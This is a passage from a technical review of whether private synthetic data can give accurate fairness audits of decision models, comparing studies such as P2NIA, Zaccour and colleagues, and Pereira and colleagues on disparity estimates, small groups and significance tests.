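Another way round the problem is to run the audited model on the real records before generating synthetic ones. The model's decision is then a column in the data, so the generator can store its relationship to the group directly. P2NIA, the scheme by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues that also offers randomised response, uses this approach.

1. The auditor tells the company which protected attribute to use and how many records to send.
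2. The company runs its model on some of its own records and adds the decisions to them.
3. It fits a differentially private generator to the traits, true outcomes and decisions together, or randomises the columns instead.
4. It sends the resulting records to the auditor, who calculates the metrics from the decisions already in the file.

The synthetic versions are made with MST or AIM. The generator must store the three-way table of group, outcome and decision, along with the three pair tables within it. When all three attributes are yes/no, the three-way table holds the eight counts in the two groups' confusion matrices. The generator also stores 12 other pair tables, chosen at random, so that the rest of each record looks plausible.

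Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested P2NIA on Adult and on a US census survey dataset of 378,816 people. They trained an income model on 80% of the records and audited it on the remaining 20%, with sex as the protected attribute. The audit aimed to estimate the gap between the sexes on that 20%, and they averaged the results over ten runs. They compared P2NIA with an auditor who knows only the possible values of each trait. This auditor makes up people by choosing their traits and true outcomes at random, then queries the model with the traits.

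At ε = 10, audits with MST and AIM came closer to the target than audits with made-up queries on the selection-rate gap, the true-positive-rate gap and the equalized odds measure. With more records, the estimates from all three versions of P2NIA improved at similar rates, while those from the made-up queries converged to a wrong value. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues varied the privacy budget with 5,000 records, the made-up queries gave the worst estimates at every budget on Adult. On the census survey data, randomised response improved more slowly but more predictably than MST and AIM.

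The paper shows the errors only in charts, but a rough calculation gives their likely size. McKenna and colleagues' formula for the competition entry includes a tiny probability, δ, that the privacy guarantee fails. If δ is 10⁻⁹ and the privacy budget is split equally among the 16 tables, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 4 people at ε = 10 and 37 at ε = 1. For a group of 2,000, roughly the number of women in the Adult audit set, with 10% selected, the resulting error in the selection rate is about 0.2 percentage points at ε = 10 and 1.7 at ε = 1. Sampling alone gives an error of about 0.7 points, so the forced tables should give a good audit at ε = 10 and a noticeably worse one at ε = 1.

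The paper argues that the estimates are unbiased because the generator stores every table that the metrics need. This is only approximately true, since the fitting program changes the noisy counts to make them consistent and remove negative values. In the 1940 census demonstration, a true count of 23 became −21 after noise and 0 after fitting. The paper also reports only the size of the gaps, so its results can't show whether any audit identified the wrong group as disadvantaged.

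### What the records add to a table of counts

The company could instead have added noise to the table that P2NIA forces into the generator and sent it directly to the auditor. At ε = 1, the Laplace mechanism adds noise of about 1.4 people to each of the table's eight cells. In the group of 2,000, the error in the selection rate would be about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.7 from the synthetic records, because the whole privacy budget goes to one table. The auditor would also know the exact distribution of the noise and could widen the confidence interval to account for it.

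Garcia Bourrée and colleagues did not include this option in their comparison. The made-up queries are a weak baseline because they ignore how traits are distributed among real people, so almost any method that uses the real records should beat them. McKenna and colleagues' AIM experiments included a baseline that answers the listed questions with noisy counts and produces no records, so such a test is easy to set up.

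Synthetic rows work with any audit software that expects one row per person, and their totals all agree with each other. Their main advantage is that the auditor can ask new questions later, such as whether the gap persists among people with the same education, but the rows are least trustworthy for answering those questions.

Suppose the model's decisions depend only on education, and group B's better education gives it a 20-point lead in selection rate. P2NIA preserves this lead because it stores the table of group by decision. If it also stores the table of group by education, but none that links education to the decision, education has no effect on decisions within a group in the synthetic data. An auditor who compares people with the same education would find a 20-point gap that doesn't exist in the real records, and wrongly conclude that the model treats equally educated people differently.

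If the company picks the other tables at random, it will probably leave out the table of education by decision. The Adult file has 14 columns, including the outcome and the decision, which make 91 pairs. Three pairs must be included, so 12 random picks from the other 88 have about a one-in-seven chance of including education by decision. The synthetic file still has an education column, and nothing in the file shows that the column is unreliable for studying how education relates to the decision.

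An auditor cannot use the attached decisions to detect a dishonest company either. If the auditor ran the live model on the synthetic rows, the results would often differ from the decisions in the file even if the company were honest, because the generator draws each decision from a few tables and never applies the model to the invented person. P2NIA relies on the company to use its real model in step 2, as an audit from counts does.

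The case for synthetic records is stronger when the auditor has many questions. The 14 columns of the Adult file give 364 possible three-attribute tables, and under the Gaussian noise that MST and AIM use, publishing them all directly would put about 19 times as much noise in each as publishing only one. A generator can measure a few well-chosen tables and estimate the rest. For an audit, an AIM workload of tables that each combine group, decision and one other trait would be better than random pairs. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues did not try this, and it would not cover questions that involve several traits at once. The auditor would still have to list the questions in advance, as with noisy counts. It would be sensible to take the main gap from a separately released noisy table and use the synthetic rows only for questions that the measured tables cover.

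### Generators that remove bias

Some generators, such as FairGAN, deliberately change the relationship between group and outcome. According to *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, these methods assume that the real data is biased and aim for a different distribution, in which certain attributes that are related in the real records are independent.

An audit on such data measures the target the generator was built to meet. With the income figures above, a generator that enforces equal outcomes might give both groups a 35% share of high earners. The real gap of 20 points would then be missing, and more synthetic data would not restore it. If the generator also removes traces of group from the other traits, the audited model will select similar shares of both groups, even if it selects very different shares of them among real people. If the generator changes only the outcomes, the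 selection-rate gap survives, but the true-positive-rate gap is wrong because it is calculated from the altered outcomes. Attaching the model's decisions before generation does not help if the generator evens them out too.

Yuan and Wang exclude these generators from their proposal for this reason. Companies may still have data from them, because developers use it to train models, and might offer it to an auditor as "fair synthetic data". *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* calls a generator fair if it reproduces every group equally well, which is what an auditor needs, but most earlier work on fair generators uses the word to mean that the method has removed a bias. The auditor should ask for the generator's objective and any fairness constraints in its settings, and reject the data if either pushes the groups towards equal outcomes or decisions.

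## What happened when audits on synthetic records were checked against real ones

Zaccour and colleagues directly tested whether auditors reach the right conclusion from synthetic records. They repeated their simulated audits of the recidivism and health insurance models with synthetic records in place of the original audit records, and compared the results with the baseline audits.

They used four generators, three of them from the open-source library Synthetic Data Vault: a Gaussian copula, CTGAN, and CopulaGAN, a variant of CTGAN that reshapes the numeric columns before training. The fourth was PrivBayes, run with privacy budgets of 1 and 5. For each generator and dataset, they made 100 synthetic samples. They fitted the generator to 7,500 randomly chosen real records for recidivism and 20,000 for insurance, and generated the same number of synthetic records.

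The table shows the share of estimates that fell inside the baseline interval when the auditor had the original model and the model's racial gap was the real, fairly small one. For comparison, the "real records" column gives the scores for random real samples of about 6,200 people (recidivism) and 20,000 people (insurance).

| Audit and metric | Real records | Gaussian copula | CopulaGAN | CTGAN | PrivBayes, ε = 1 |
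|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism, selection-rate gap | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Recidivism, average odds gap | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Recidivism, true-positive-rate gap | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Insurance, selection-rate gap | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Insurance, average odds gap | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Insurance, true-positive-rate gap | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

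Even very small real samples did better than synthetic ones on most rows. For the selection-rate gap, the share was 0.24 with about 230 real parolees and at best 0.14 with 7,500 synthetic ones.

With the very large artificial gap, all the shares were 0.00 for every generator, dataset and metric, including when the auditor had to train a copy of the model on the synthetic records.

The synthetic records understated every gap that the baseline audit found, and most of the errors were of this kind. PrivBayes samples suggested parity every time, with identical confidence intervals whether the real gap was small or very large. The other three generators showed a bigger gap when the real one was bigger, but it was still much too small.

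Raising the PrivBayes privacy budget from 1 to 5 changed almost nothing, so privacy noise is probably not the main cause. More likely, the network of attributes left out the link between race and the traits the model uses.

### A high score from a generator that always shows parity

In the recidivism audit, 84% of the PrivBayes estimates of the true-positive-rate gap fell inside the baseline interval, almost the same share as with real records. This is weak evidence that the synthetic data preserved the gap, because PrivBayes estimates are close to parity whatever the true gap is, and the audited model happens to be close to parity on this metric. An auditor who ignored the data and reported no gap would also have scored well. On the selection-rate gap, where the true value is −0.07, only 7% of the estimates from the same synthetic files fell inside the interval.

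A data holder could make a poor generator look safe by reporting only one favourable score. A score is informative only if the baseline interval for that metric excludes zero.

CTGAN scored 0.25 on the same metric, probably because of the opposite fault. If estimates near zero fall inside the interval, most of CTGAN's estimates must be some way from zero. They would then show a difference in true-positive rates that the real model doesn't have, and an auditor could raise a false alarm.

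On the recidivism selection-rate gap, the Gaussian copula's score rose from 0.14 with the original model to 0.34 with a copy of it, and PrivBayes's score rose from 0.07 to 0.24. These increases are unlikely to mean that using a copy gives a better audit. The auditor tests the copy on only 30% of the synthetic records, so the estimates vary more, and more of them probably land inside the interval by luck.

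### How hard the test was

An auditor could still detect the disparity even with a share of 0.00. The artificial recidivism gap is roughly 0.6 to 0.9, depending on whether people with a negative prediction kept their recorded race, and the baseline interval is only about 0.05 wide. A synthetic estimate of 0.4 would fall outside that interval and still reveal a serious problem. For PrivBayes the verdict clearly changes, because its estimates are near zero. Zaccour and colleagues do not report how many verdicts changed for the other three generators.

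The artificial gap was also unusually hard to preserve, because it tied race to decisions that depend on 18 features. But the synthetic records did badly in the audits with small gaps too, and those used people's recorded race, so the artificial design cannot be the only reason they failed.

The choice of generators also matters. Zaccour and colleagues call PrivBayes state of the art but cite a 2017 article for it, and they did not test MST or AIM. They don't report making any generator preserve the table of race by outcome or race by decision. Preserving such a table improved Yuan and Wang's results, and P2NIA requires it.

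The paper doesn't make clear whether the generators received the model's decisions as a column or the auditor ran the model on the finished synthetic records. The results suggest the latter. Once 95% of the people with a positive prediction belonged to one group, race and decision would have been among the most closely related columns in any file that included both. PrivBayes builds its network from the strongest relationships it finds, so it should have preserved this one if both columns had been there, but its synthetic data showed no gap.

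If this reading is right, the experiment tests audits in which the auditor receives a general-purpose synthetic file and queries the model with it, rather than the P2NIA design, in which the company attaches the decisions first.

### How far the advice against synthetic data follows

Zaccour and colleagues conclude that synthetic data should not replace real data in fairness evaluations. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a narrower warning against synthetic data, especially when it lacks documentation or guarantees of validity. In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, a plain-language summary of the research, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) write more broadly that synthetic data "is not the answer".

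If auditors don't know what the generator stored and find no gap between groups in a synthetic file, they can't tell whether the model is fair or the synthetic data lost the gap. The paper notes that some audits already use synthetic data, and that the consultancy Deloitte and the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit both present it as a useful tool.

Tests of four generators are not enough to support the broader claim. Zaccour and colleagues got accurate metrics from noisy counts, and a generator made to reproduce those counts should be able to give roughly accurate metrics too, though usually with more noise. Results were also better in *Beyond Internal Data*, where metrics from synthetic test sets closely matched the real ones and were more accurate than those from the baseline methods in almost every case, except for the disparate impact ratio by race on the Adult dataset.

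### Earlier studies of models trained on private synthetic data

Older studies examined whether developers could train and test models on differentially private synthetic data and trust the results. These studies compare fairness gaps measured on synthetic and real records, though they do not audit models already in use.

In *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models*, Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2021) made synthetic datasets with PrivBayes and two versions of QUAIL, a method that combines a private generator with a private classifier. They made ten datasets for each setting, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 10, and trained logistic regression and random forest models on them. They tested each model on synthetic records, as a developer without real data would, and on real records, as happens after launch.

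The models generally looked fairer on the synthetic records than on real ones. With PrivBayes, the only exception was the Adult dataset at ε = 0.1. The study reports the direction of these differences but not their size, so its results don't show how many pass-fail verdicts would change.

It does give figures for another problem. Pereira and colleagues made a "fair" version of COMPAS by changing the recorded outcomes of people near the decision boundary until the bias disappeared. A model trained on those records treated the two racial groups almost alike. The table shows how the share of real defendants predicted to reoffend changed when they trained the model on synthetic versions of those records instead.

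| Training records | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Real, with edited outcomes | 49% | 46% |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 59% | 30% |
| PrivBayes, ε = 0.1 | 56% | 53% |
| QUAIL with PATE-CTGAN, ε = 10 | 48% | 53% |
| QUAIL with DP-CTGAN, ε = 10 | 46% | 57% |

At ε = 10, PrivBayes widened a gap from 3 percentage points to 29, compared with 20 in the original COMPAS data. The model trained on PrivBayes records cleared only 57% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 83% of the white ones, while the model trained on real records cleared 69% of both groups. One QUAIL version produced an 11-point gap in the other direction. PrivBayes produced a smaller gap at the stronger privacy setting, probably because the noise weakened the link between the traits and the outcome.

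### Eight generators at ε = 5

Pereira and colleagues extended this work in 2023 with seven generators and added an eighth, AIM, in the version they published in 2024. AIM replaced MWEM PGM, the method it builds on, at the top of their fairness rankings. Four of the eight generators use neural networks. DP-GAN and DP-CTGAN add noise during training. PATE-GAN and PATE-CTGAN split the real records among several "teacher" networks and add noise to the teachers' combined answers.

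The table shows the average selection-rate gap over ten rounds for logistic regression models trained and tested on synthetic records with ε = 5. The first row shows the gap for the same kind of model trained and tested on real records. A positive gap on Adult means the model gives positive predictions to men more often than to women, and a negative gap on COMPAS means it predicts reoffending more often for Black defendants.

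| Records | Adult | COMPAS | COMPAS with edited outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.189 | −0.205 | −0.025 |
| AIM | 0.184 | −0.204 | 0.020 |
| MWEM PGM | 0.159 | −0.190 | 0.015 |
| PrivBayes | 0.043 | −0.153 | 0.005 |
| MST | 0.072 | −0.101 | −0.090 |
| DP-GAN | 0.253 | −0.089 | 0.096 |
| DP-CTGAN | 0.000 | 0.001 | −0.004 |
| PATE-CTGAN | 0.000 | −0.009 | 0.000 |
| PATE-GAN | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

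If the auditor treats any gap above 0.1 as a disparity, 9 of the 24 synthetic verdicts differ from the real ones, and all 9 are missed disparities. At a threshold of 0.05, 9 verdicts again differ, with 7 missed disparities and 2 false alarms. AIM and MWEM PGM cause none of these errors.

Synthetic records that closely reproduced a model's accuracy did not always reproduce its fairness gaps. Pereira and colleagues measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A model trained on MST data had an AUC of 0.647 on MST's synthetic COMPAS records, close to its 0.662 on real records. An auditor who compared only accuracy would have accepted the synthetic file, although it understated the model's racial gap by nearly half.

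MST's results on the edited COMPAS data fit the mechanism in which a gap passes through a third attribute. In the edited data, 45.4% of Black and 49.3% of white defendants were marked as reoffenders. In MST's records the rates were 48.5% and 44.6%, which reversed the order of the groups. The editing had left the defendants' prior crimes unchanged, so a tree that links race to the outcome only through other traits could bring back the difference that the editing had removed. A model trained on MST's records had a gap of −0.185 on real people, compared with −0.025 for the model trained on real records.

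As with PATE-GAN, PATE-CTGAN's gaps on Adult were zero because the model predicted a high income for almost nobody. In the synthetic records, 5.6% of women and 5.8% of men had a high income, compared with 10.9% and 30.3% in the real data. The model was still right about 89% of women and 70% of men, the same accuracy as predicting a low income for everybody. Its AUC on real records was 0.343, worse than guessing. Auditors should look at each group's selection rate as well as the gap.

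The published figures for neural-network generators on COMPAS are less dependable. One table in the study lists a gap of −0.008 for the PATE-CTGAN model on real records, but the table of positive predictions shows rates of 72% for Black defendants and 98% for white defendants, a gap of 0.26. The two tables are also inconsistent for DP-GAN, so the apparent reversal of its gap may not be real. They agree closely for AIM, MWEM PGM, MST and PrivBayes.

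The results for AIM are the best evidence that private synthetic records can give an auditor the right gap, but two things made the study's task easier. The COMPAS file had only three traits besides race and the outcome, so a few small tables cover most of it, whereas Zaccour and colleagues' models used 18 features. The study also used logistic regression, which adds up the effects of separate traits, while the boosted trees in Zaccour and colleagues' simulation can respond to combinations that no small table records. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 version of the study trained a model on real records and then tested it on synthetic ones.

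In their summary, Zaccour and colleagues argue that auditors should take a worrying disparity seriously even when the data is imperfect, because incomplete data usually hides disparities. That is a sensible default for synthetic records too, but synthetic data can also exaggerate disparities. On the edited COMPAS data, MST and DP-GAN both produced gaps of more than 0.08, compared with a real gap of 0.025. On Adult, DP-GAN produced a true-positive-rate gap of 0.641, compared with a real gap of 0.173.

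### Repairing models trained on synthetic records

In *Where to Intervene*, a benchmark from July 2026, Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested what a developer can do about such gaps. They trained models on private synthetic data and applied eight standard methods for reducing bias. The datasets were Adult, COMPAS, census income records from Utah and an artificial dataset with built-in bias. They mainly used the generator AIM, with some tests of MST, and tried 12 privacy budgets from 0.05 to 20, running each experiment 20 times.

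The bias-reduction methods shrank the true-positive-rate gap by 0.12 on average and the selection-rate gap by 0.09, compared with uncorrected models trained on the same synthetic data. Each of these gaps shrank in roughly three-quarters of about 21,000 paired comparisons. However, the accuracy gap between groups grew by 0.02 on average.

Methods that adjust a finished model's decisions worked best. One of them, reject option classification, changes decisions for people close to the cut-off. Another, equalized odds post-processing, changes some decisions at random, with probabilities chosen to even out the groups' error rates.

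Angelozzi and Arcolezi calculated every final metric on real held-out records. Their benchmark therefore shows how models behave after training on synthetic data, but not whether an audit on synthetic data would have found the same gaps.

One supplementary experiment comes closer to an audit. The methods that adjust decisions need a separate set of records to measure each group's error rates. Angelozzi and Arcolezi replaced the real records in that set with private synthetic ones, and the two best methods still gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy on real people, although the noise had a more visible effect below ε = 1. AIM's records must have preserved enough of the groups' error rates to guide the adjustments. But the models were trained on the same synthetic data, so the experiment does not show that the records would give accurate error rates for a model trained on real records.

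Models trained on MST's synthetic data were much less accurate than models trained on real data, even at weak privacy settings. This matches other evidence that MST's errors come from the limits of its tree as well as from the noise.

### The studies side by side

The table includes two earlier tests, one by Yuan and Wang and one by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (P2NIA), because both audited a fixed model. The verdict counts use a threshold of 0.05 for Yuan and Wang and 0.1 for the 2023–24 study.

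| Study | Design | Generators | Direction of error | Change of verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and Wang | Real-data models tested on synthetic records | The 2018 NIST competition winner | Gaps mostly too small | 14 of 30 changed: 12 missed disparities, 2 false alarms |
| Zaccour and colleagues | Original model, or a copy, tested on synthetic records | Gaussian copula, CTGAN, CopulaGAN, PrivBayes | Gaps too small; PrivBayes always near parity | PrivBayes missed even very large gaps; no counts for the others |
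| Garcia Bourrée and colleagues | Company attaches the decisions before making the records | MST, AIM | Small errors at ε = 10 | Not reported |
| Pereira and colleagues, 2021 | Models trained on synthetic records, tested on synthetic and real ones | PrivBayes, two QUAIL versions | Models usually looked fairer on synthetic records | Not reported; some fair models became unfair |
| Pereira and colleagues, 2023–24 | As in 2021 | Eight, including AIM, MWEM PGM and MST | AIM and MWEM PGM close; most others too small | 9 of 24 changed, all missed disparities |
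| Angelozzi and Arcolezi | Models trained on synthetic records, tested only on real ones | AIM, MST | Not measured | Not measured |

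## Small and overlapping groups

Most studies so far compare two large groups, such as women and men. Auditors often need to compare smaller groups, because a model can treat women and men alike overall and still treat older Black women badly. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 groups, some of which may contain only a few dozen people. Synthetic or anonymised data is usually least accurate for the smallest groups.

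### Why errors concentrate there

Chance makes a small group harder to reproduce accurately. If a model approves 30% of a group and the generator is trained on only 40 members of that group, the approval rate among those 40 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The generator learns the rate in that sample. Privacy noise makes this worse because it is as large for a count of 12 as for a count of 12,000.

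The generator also uses one structure for everybody, which mostly reflects the majority. MST, for example, links the pairs of attributes that are most strongly related in the whole file. Suppose that half of every group has a degree and half works full-time. In a group that makes up 10% of the file, the people with degrees are exactly the people who work full-time, while in the other 90% the two traits are unrelated. The differences between the real table of proportions and the one expected for unrelated traits add up to 1.0 within the small group, but only 0.1 in the whole file. A pair with a modest relationship among the majority can therefore score higher, and MST may leave out the link between degrees and full-time work. If it does, the synthetic members of the small group will follow the majority's pattern.

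Rosenblatt, Stoyanovich and Musco (2024) suspect in *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact* that this kind of selection explains much of the poor performance others have measured for minority groups.

### Group size and complexity, tested separately

Small groups may also differ from large ones in how complicated their records are. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, separated the effects of group size and complexity by simulating the "real" data. They used six yes/no attributes, one of which was the group, and drew 40,000 records from each of ten random versions. In the base setting, the two groups were equally large. In the other settings, they cut one group to 10% of the records, gave it a more complicated structure (one attribute depended on three others instead of two), or did both.

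Every generator reproduced the small group less accurately than the large one, even without privacy noise. When the groups were the same size but one was more complicated, simpler generators such as MST did worse on the complicated group, while more flexible ones mostly did not. Small size and complexity also reinforced each other. A version of AIM without noise handled the complicated group when it was large, but when it was also small, the accuracy gap was wider than group size alone had produced. Andrey and colleagues think AIM had selected a structure that suited the majority and was too simple for the minority.

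They then used census survey records on nearly 490,000 people in five US states, with about ten white people for every Black person. The table shows how much AIM's two-attribute tables differed from the real ones, on the same 0-to-100 scale as the earlier MST results (lower is better).

| Generator fitted to | Privacy | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
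| Everyone | ε = 1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Each group separately | ε = 1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| Everyone | ε = 10 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Each group separately | ε = 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Everyone | No noise | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| Each group separately | No noise | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

A distance of 8 means that 8% of the group's synthetic members are in the wrong cell of the table. If a model's decisions depended only on those two attributes, its selection rate could be wrong by up to 8 points for Black men and 2 for white men, so the gap between the two rates could be wrong by up to 10.

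These Black groups have roughly 18,000 training records each, too many for sampling error to explain distances of 8 to 12. Most of the error must therefore come from the shared structure. Weighted by group size, the four distances at ε = 10 average about 2.6, which hides the large distances for the Black groups. The review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends calculating such scores for each subgroup for this reason.

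Removing the noise made the shared generator worse for everyone. Andrey and colleagues traced a similar effect in their invented data to AIM stopping early when the budget is large, before it has measured enough tables. They don't explain the census result, but an auditor can't assume that a weaker privacy guarantee means more accurate data.

### A separate generator for each group

Fitting each group separately uses no extra privacy budget, because the groups don't overlap. But the groups then share no information, so a relationship that is the same for everybody has to be estimated again in each group, with its own noise.

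At ε = 10 the method almost halved the distances for Black men and women. At ε = 1 it barely changed them, and models trained on the separately generated records ranked Black people's incomes less accurately than those trained on records from the shared generator.

Fitting each group separately also makes totals for the whole population noisier. If each of k groups gets its own noise, the noise in their sum is √k times as large as the noise in a single total, or about six times for 40 groups. Rosenblatt, Stoyanovich and Musco show that this is close to the worst case for estimating averages, and that the increase is smaller when a few large groups dominate, as they usually do. In their tests with MST, AIM and a third generator, the overall quality loss was small.

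The method requires the size of each group. Rosenblatt, Stoyanovich and Musco assume that the sizes are available from public sources, while Andrey and colleagues use 1% of the privacy budget to count them. At ε = 1, this adds noise with a standard deviation of about 140 people to each group's size, which hardly matters for a group of 18,000 but could be larger than a group of 100.

### Groups that grow or shrink

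Private generators can also change a group's size. Suppose a table has 100 cells per group, and a group of 50 people fills only 10 of them. At ε = 0.5, the Laplace mechanism adds noise to every cell, including the 90 empty ones. If the generator sets negative counts to zero and keeps positive ones, each empty cell gains one person on average. The group grows from 50 to about 140, and nearly two-thirds of its members come from the noise. A group of 5,000 that fills every cell hardly changes in size.

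Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, found that whether group sizes become more or less equal depends on the generator. PrivBayes, which sets negative counts to zero in this way, made them more equal (the "Robin Hood" effect). PATE-GAN enlarged the majority at the minority's expense (the "Matthew" effect, after the biblical line that whoever has will be given more). Both effects generally grew as the privacy guarantee became stronger. DP-WGAN roughly kept the proportions on two datasets at ε above 0.1, but not on a third dataset with 20 categories.

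PATE-GAN could also lose a category completely. When Ganev and colleagues cut the number of 8s in a set of handwritten digits to a tenth, the model produced no 8s, even without privacy noise.

Shrinking a minority group in the training data can make models less fair. Bullwinkel, Grabarz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, trained models on differentially private synthetic versions of COMPAS, Adult and a newer census income dataset, and tested them on real records. They used each of four generators to make 80 versions of each dataset, at ε from 1 to 8. For every dataset they tracked the smallest of the four combinations of group and outcome, such as women with high incomes.

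Three of the generators often reduced this combination's share of the records, and models trained on their synthetic records usually had larger gaps in error rates. On the newer income data, the gaps were nearly twice as large as with real training data. MST kept the proportions almost exactly and did not make the models less fair. The privacy budget made little difference.

Bullwinkel and colleagues reduced the harm by deleting real records until all four combinations were equally large, then fitting the generator. This may help a developer, but it would make the data unsuitable for an audit because, like a bias-removing generator, it erases real differences in outcomes.

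Synthetic data can also have the right number of people in each group but inaccurate records for them. MST preserved group sizes in this study, but in the census comparison its average distance for Black men was about 16, twice AIM's.

### Overlapping groups in hospital data

*MedEqualizer* (Salarian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted overlapping groups in synthetic copies of MIMIC-III, a database of 38,623 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. About 2.4% of the patients are Asian, 43% are women and 15% are 45 or younger. If these traits were unrelated, the database would contain only about 60 young Asian women.

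The team used three neural-network generators without privacy noise. It divided each group's share of the synthetic file by its share of the real one, and called the group highly overrepresented if the ratio was above 1.25, highly underrepresented if below 0.8, and equitably represented if between about 0.9 and 1.11. The paper describes the groups as combinations of age, race and sex, but there are only 40 such combinations and the totals fit 80 groups. The counts probably also separate patients who died from those who survived.

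To correct the imbalance, the team added synthetic patients to every combination of sex, race and age that had fewer than 150 real patients, bringing each up to 150. It kept only batches that resembled the real data and could not easily be distinguished from real patients by a simple classifier. It then refitted the generator to the enlarged file. The table shows the number of groups in each category before and after.

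| Generator | Highly overrepresented | Highly underrepresented | Equitably represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGAN | 17 → 14 | 25 → 12 | 31 → 44 |
| HealthGAN | 26 → 15 | 24 → 13 | 25 → 47 (or 38) |
| CTGAN | 32 → 26 | 21 → 16 | 22 → 31 |

The paper gives both 47 and 38 for HealthGAN. With either figure, more than a quarter of the groups were still highly over- or underrepresented for every generator after the correction.

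Errors like these can change an audit's result when groups are defined partly by outcome. CTGAN produced far too many Black men who died. If the real death rate were 10% and the synthetic file had 25% too many deaths but the right number of survivors, its death rate would be about 12%. An auditor would then calculate true-positive rates for a group whose outcomes are partly invented.

Salarian and colleagues did not measure any model's fairness gaps on the data. Their correction also can't add information about a small group, since the extra patients come from generators trained on the same few real ones. If the first round gets a relationship wrong, the second round learns the mistake from more records.

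### False differences in small cells

A few invented records can create a gap in approval rates between a small group and a large one. Suppose a model approves 10% of each group, 2 of 20 people in one and 200 of 2,000 in the other. If noise adds four approved people to each, the small group's rate rises to 25% (6 of 24) and the large group's stays at about 10%. At ε = 0.5, the Laplace mechanism adds four or more people to a count in about 7% of releases. With 40 groups, an auditor can expect a few such errors in every file.

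Ganev and colleagues found another kind of false signal. For some tests, they balanced the real data so that exactly half of each group had a positive outcome, which left no relationship between group and outcome. At low privacy budgets, PATE-GAN's synthetic data contained a relationship between the two.

*Memisis* (2026) presents a tool for evaluating synthetic health data and tests it by comparing false-positive rates by race and sex in a schizophrenia dataset, using 1,000 real rows and 500 synthetic rows from each of six generators. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic records, best preserved the high rate of misdiagnosis among Black men. According to the paper, the Asian and Hispanic groups were so small that their estimates may be unreliable.

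### Significance tests on synthetic records

Auditors normally use a significance test or a confidence interval to avoid mistaking chance differences between groups for real ones. A test at the 5% level should find a difference between two identical groups only 5% of the time. On synthetic records it can find one far more often, because the test is calculated as if the records were independent observations, without accounting for the generator's errors.

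In *Does differentially private synthetic data lead to synthetic discoveries?*, Montoya Perez, Movahedi and colleagues (2024) drew two groups from the same distribution, made differentially private synthetic copies and tested for a difference, 1,000 times at each setting. In one example with 500 records and ε = 0.1, the p-value was 0.895 on the real data and 0.00002 on the synthetic data.

| Method | False discoveries, where the target is 5% |
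|---|---|
| Noisy table, negative counts set to zero | Well above 5% below ε = 5, but close to 5% at ε = 1 with 20,000 records |
| Private-PGM | The same pattern |
| MWEM | Above 5% even at ε = 10 |
| A private neural-network generator | Very high, and higher with weaker privacy |
| Smoothed table | Controlled at every budget, but misses most real differences below ε = 5 |
| Private test on the real data, no synthetic records | Close to 5% at every budget |

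The paper shows the exact rates only in charts. Montoya Perez and colleagues set the generators to preserve every table of one or two attributes, including the one linking group to the measured trait. So preserving that table helps to keep a real gap but does not prevent false gaps. The errors also appeared in a chi-squared test on a yes/no trait, the usual test for comparing selection rates.

Synthetic data without privacy noise has the same problem. In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023) treated the Adult dataset as a complete population, drew 200 samples of 5,000 people and made a synthetic file of 5,000 records from each. They checked how often an ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true value.

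| Source of the 5,000 records | Average age | Effect of age on income |
|---|---|---|
| Real sample | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| Synthpop, a set of statistical models | 83.5% | 70.5% |
| Synthpop, corrected interval | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| CTGAN, default settings | 12.2% | 59.4% |
| CTGAN, corrected interval | 13.2% | 77.2% |

With CTGAN, a test would have rejected the true average age 88% of the time. In a separate simulation, the problem got worse as the dataset grew, because CTGAN's errors shrank more slowly than the standard formula assumes.

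The correction multiplies the usual standard error by √(1 + m/n), where m is the number of synthetic records and n is the number of real records used to generate them. If σ is the standard deviation of one record, the corrected error is σ√(1/m + 1/n), which stays above σ/√n however large m is. For a group of 40 real people with a 30% approval rate and 4,000 synthetic records, the usual confidence interval is about ±1.4 percentage points and the corrected one is about ±14.

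Decruyenaere and colleagues call this a minimum correction. It assumes that the generator's model is correct and that its errors shrink at the normal rate, so it is a reasonable starting point for simple statistical generators but inadequate for neural networks. It also does not account for privacy noise.

If the auditor also has some real records, combining them with the synthetic ones is safer than testing the synthetic ones alone. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) proposes a way to do this while limiting false discoveries. In one of its tests, two groups of real images had similar distributions but their synthetic versions did not, and testing the synthetic images alone produced very many false discoveries.

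### When synthetic records beat a few real ones

Audits on real data are also unreliable for small groups, and some researchers argue that synthetic records can give a better estimate. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) fit the generator CTGAN to the real test set, generate many extra members of each small group and run the model on them. The generator learns from everyone in the test set how traits and outcomes are related, and uses this to fill in the small group.

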